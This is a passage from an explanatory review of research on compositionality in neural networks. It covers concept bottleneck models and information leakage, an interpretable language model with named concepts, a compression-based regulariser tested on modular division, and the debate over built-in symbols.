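Supplying the right symbols may not be enough either. In *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, Shahid and Rothe (2026) trained networks on pictures of logic puzzles such as Sudoku. A network that learned to go from the picture to the finished solution in one step failed on new digits, new kinds of rule and longer chains of deduction. A network that refined its answer over many steps, with feedback at each step, did well on all three, although the researchers added the new kinds of rule to its logic at test time.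 Shahid and Rothe conclude that reasoning needs its own training objective. But the successful network's architecture also had a loop that the other lacked, so the objective may not explain all of the improvement.

### Units with names

A concept bottleneck model builds in the concepts instead of the operations. For example, the first part of the network takes a picture of a bird and scores it on a fixed list of concepts, such as "black wings" and "medium-sized". The second part uses those scores to predict the species. Training rewards both accurate concept scores and the right species. If the model gives "black wings" too low a score, a user can correct it, and the species prediction will change accordingly.

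The basic architecture guarantees that the prediction depends only on the scores, but a score can still contain information other than the concept it is named after.

Suppose the only species are crows and ravens, and all of them have black wings. Then black wings can't be used to identify a bird's species. But if the "black wings" unit outputs 0.8 for every crow and 0.9 for every raven, the second part of the network can use its output to distinguish the two species perfectly. The unit is still correct about the wings every time, since both numbers mean "probably present".

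Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines the kind in this example as I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), meaning that the unit's output carries more information about the answer than the true concept does. With equal numbers of crows and ravens, the output carries one bit and the true concept carries none. A unit can also leak information about another concept.

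Training causes leakage because it rewards the right answer, and extra information in a unit helps the model produce it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* illustrates this with a unit labelled "young" that also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict "male". The 2025 paper notes that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly lower the model's performance.

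One way to expose leakage is to give every picture the concept labels of another picture and retrain the model. The labels can't help tell species apart, so high accuracy means that the model is using information they don't supply. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found no sign of leakage in its own new design with this test, while an existing design, LF-CBM, leaked strongly through the exact sizes of its concept scores.

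Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would close the channel in the crow and raven example, but the model could then no longer tell the two species apart. Other designs represent each concept with a vector instead of one number. This improves accuracy, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that it tends to increase leakage.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared the leakage of four designs, measured as how much more information about the answer the predicted concepts carry than the true ones. The basic design scored 0.052, two more elaborate designs scored 0.098 and 0.108, and a fourth scored 0.002. But the fourth predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so training does little to push extra information into its concept units.

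Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If "scales" isn't on the list, for example, a model can't reliably recognise reptiles unless other units carry the missing information. Such leakage is benign if the model still responds properly to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training models to give the right answer when a user has set all the concepts to their true values.

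That standard is reasonable for a tool that doctors or birdwatchers use, but it is too weak for a constituent, because a "black wings" unit that separates crows from ravens may do something quite different for blackbirds.

Even a bottleneck without leakage wouldn't be systematic in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, because a list of concepts doesn't show who is chasing whom.

### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

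Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, extended the idea to Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs. They first used other models to compile more than 33,000 concepts and label over a trillion words and word pieces of training text. Just before the model's output, they inserted a module that splits each activation h into three parts:

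h = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The known part is a sum of vectors for the named concepts, each multiplied by how active the concept is. The unknown part is a similar sum over a much larger set of concepts that are not named in advance. Since the output layer is linear, the score of each possible next word is a sum of contributions from the three parts. If "sports" contributes 2.1 to a word's score of 3.0, switching "sports" off lowers the score to exactly 0.9.

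This arithmetic holds for any set of concept vectors, even random ones, because the remainder is whatever the other two parts leave out. It lets an analyst calculate a vector's effect on the output, but it doesn't guarantee that the vector's label is accurate. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that training still has to make the concepts useful. They randomly drop the remainder during training so that the model relies on it less, and they add a loss that compares the named concepts with the labels.

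Those labels apply to whole passages, typically about 150 word pieces of web text. The training combines a concept's activity across the hidden words of a passage with the formula

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂) … (1 − kₙ)

where k₁ to kₙ are the probabilities that the unit assigns at each of those words. If a unit gives 0.5 at two words and 0 elsewhere, the passage scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. It scores the same whichever two words they are, so a "sports" unit could partly satisfy this loss by responding to words that only tend to accompany sports. Madsen and colleagues give the related example of a "sports" unit that also carries hidden information about gender. The calculation of its effect would still be exact, but the label would be incomplete.

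People rated how well different labels fitted the words associated with a sample of concepts. The automatically generated labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for labels written by people. This is good evidence that the labels make sense to readers, but the ratings do not test everything the model's vectors encode.

Fixing the list of named concepts in advance avoids one problem with sparse autoencoders, whose features can change with the random seed. But each training run still learns its own vectors for those concepts, so the "sports" vector could carry different extra information in each run.

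The module reduces performance modestly. It accounts for 4% of the model's parameters, and Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller experiments, the performance loss did not grow with scale, and measures of how well the concepts matched their labels improved. The bigger limitation for systematicity is that most of the named concepts are topics or styles, not grammatical roles, and an ordinary transformer still does all the combining of words before the module receives its result.

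### Rewarding regular activations

A builder can also leave the architecture and the concepts open and reward the network for being regular. Sheppard and colleagues do this with a second network, the unified factored organizer (UFO). It is an autoencoder, which compresses its input to a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. Its input is a pattern of activity in the main network, such as one unit's activity across many examples. The main network then trains on

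loss = task error + λ × reconstruction error

where λ sets the strength of the pressure. A symmetrical or repetitive pattern is easy to compress, while a fractured one is not. The researchers rescale every pattern to the same size first, since otherwise the main network could reduce the error just by making its activity weaker.

If the UFO learned to reconstruct every pattern, it would gradually adapt to the irregular ones and stop discouraging them. It therefore updates only on the examples it already reconstructs best, eventually just 10% of them, so the main network has to change the rest.

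The clearest test was division modulo 97, in which the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again at 0. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. There are 97 × 96 = 9,312 problems, and a small transformer trained on half of them. Networks typically memorise the training problems early and learn to solve the others only much later, a pattern researchers call grokking.

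Sheppard and colleagues counted the steps until the transformer solved at least 99% of the other half. All runs in this table used weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The UFO acted on attention weights, which determine how strongly one position draws on another.

| Training | Median steps | Runs that succeeded within 150,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay only | 98,000 | 8 of 8 |
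| With a random UFO that never learns | Not reached | 1 of 8 |
| With a UFO that learns from every example | 38,000 | 8 of 8 |
| With a UFO that learns from the most regular examples | 8,000 | 8 of 8 |

The last version needed about one-twelfth as many steps as weight decay alone. The saving in computing time is smaller because each step involves training two networks. Compression also helped by itself in some cases. In a variant that compressed a layer's attention weights for one problem at a time, even a random UFO cut the median to 33,000 steps, while one that learned cut it to 13,000.

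These results support the claim that regular activations help a network generalise, but they are weak evidence about systematicity. Each number is the dividend in 96 problems, about 48 of which were in the training half. Training therefore almost certainly included every number in both positions, which makes this a test of Hadley's weakest level. The transformers without a UFO also solved the problems eventually, so the method affected only how soon they generalised.

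The design does not guarantee the outcome. Without weight decay, the fastest version succeeded in six of eight runs, and the version that compressed individual hidden units succeeded in only one. In the picture experiments, some random seeds produced less orderly networks, and the two networks that Sheppard and colleagues present as successes drew the butterfly's body slightly less accurately. A UFO also rewards anything that is easy to compress, whether or not it corresponds to a part that can be recombined.

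The version that compresses one unit at a time needs a fixed slot for every possible input, which is feasible for 9,312 division problems but not for English sentences. The version that compresses a whole layer does not need these slots, but it was also designed for short sequences in which each position always has the same role. Sheppard and colleagues have not yet tried either version on a large language model.

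### Do symbols have to be built in?

Woydt and colleagues think better training alone has not solved Fodor and Pylyshyn's problem. They argue for models that learn symbolic representations and for architectures whose representations researchers can inspect.

Woydt and colleagues rely mainly on tests of one of the networks that Lake and Baroni trained by meta-learning. They ran the network ten times on every query from its 200 test languages, and in the worst language only 41% of its answers were correct. That language had one word for "twice" and another for "thrice", and the network mixed them up. It had several clear examples of "thrice", but the only example of "twice" contained both words. A person who already knew "thrice" could have worked out from that example that the other word meant something else.

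*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* defends the opposite view, that networks can acquire these abilities without built-in symbols, through scale and training that rewards them for recombining what they know, as meta-learning does. Russin and colleagues suggest that ordinary language-model training is a kind of meta-learning, which would explain why large models recombine concepts better than small networks trained on a single task.

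On this view, symbols are still useful for describing the problem that a person or network has to solve, such as working out what a sentence means from its grammar, but they don't necessarily describe the mechanism that solves it. *Whither symbols* also points out that transformers have some helpful design built in. Attention lets information at one position determine what the network retrieves from another, much as a computer program looks up an item in memory.

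The two sides mostly rely on different networks. Woydt and colleagues' example is a small network, so its mistakes show that this kind of practice is not always enough, but they don't show what much larger models can do. Soulos and colleagues deliberately compared their tree machine only with models trained from scratch, so outperforming those transformers doesn't show that it would outperform a large pretrained model. Nobody in either debate has trained a tree machine on as much text as a large language model receives.

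The case for practice is weakest on the amount of data it needs. *Whither symbols* estimates that people learn language from 10 million to 100 million words, while large models train on trillions, and models limited to a human amount do noticeably worse. But the ordinary transformer did better than the tree machine on GeoQuery, which has only about 500 training examples, even though built-in structure ought to be most valuable when examples are scarce. Soulos and colleagues suggest that the questions were too varied, and the examples too few, for their machine to find a compositional solution. Its operations could rearrange any tree correctly, but it still had to learn from those few examples which trees to build.
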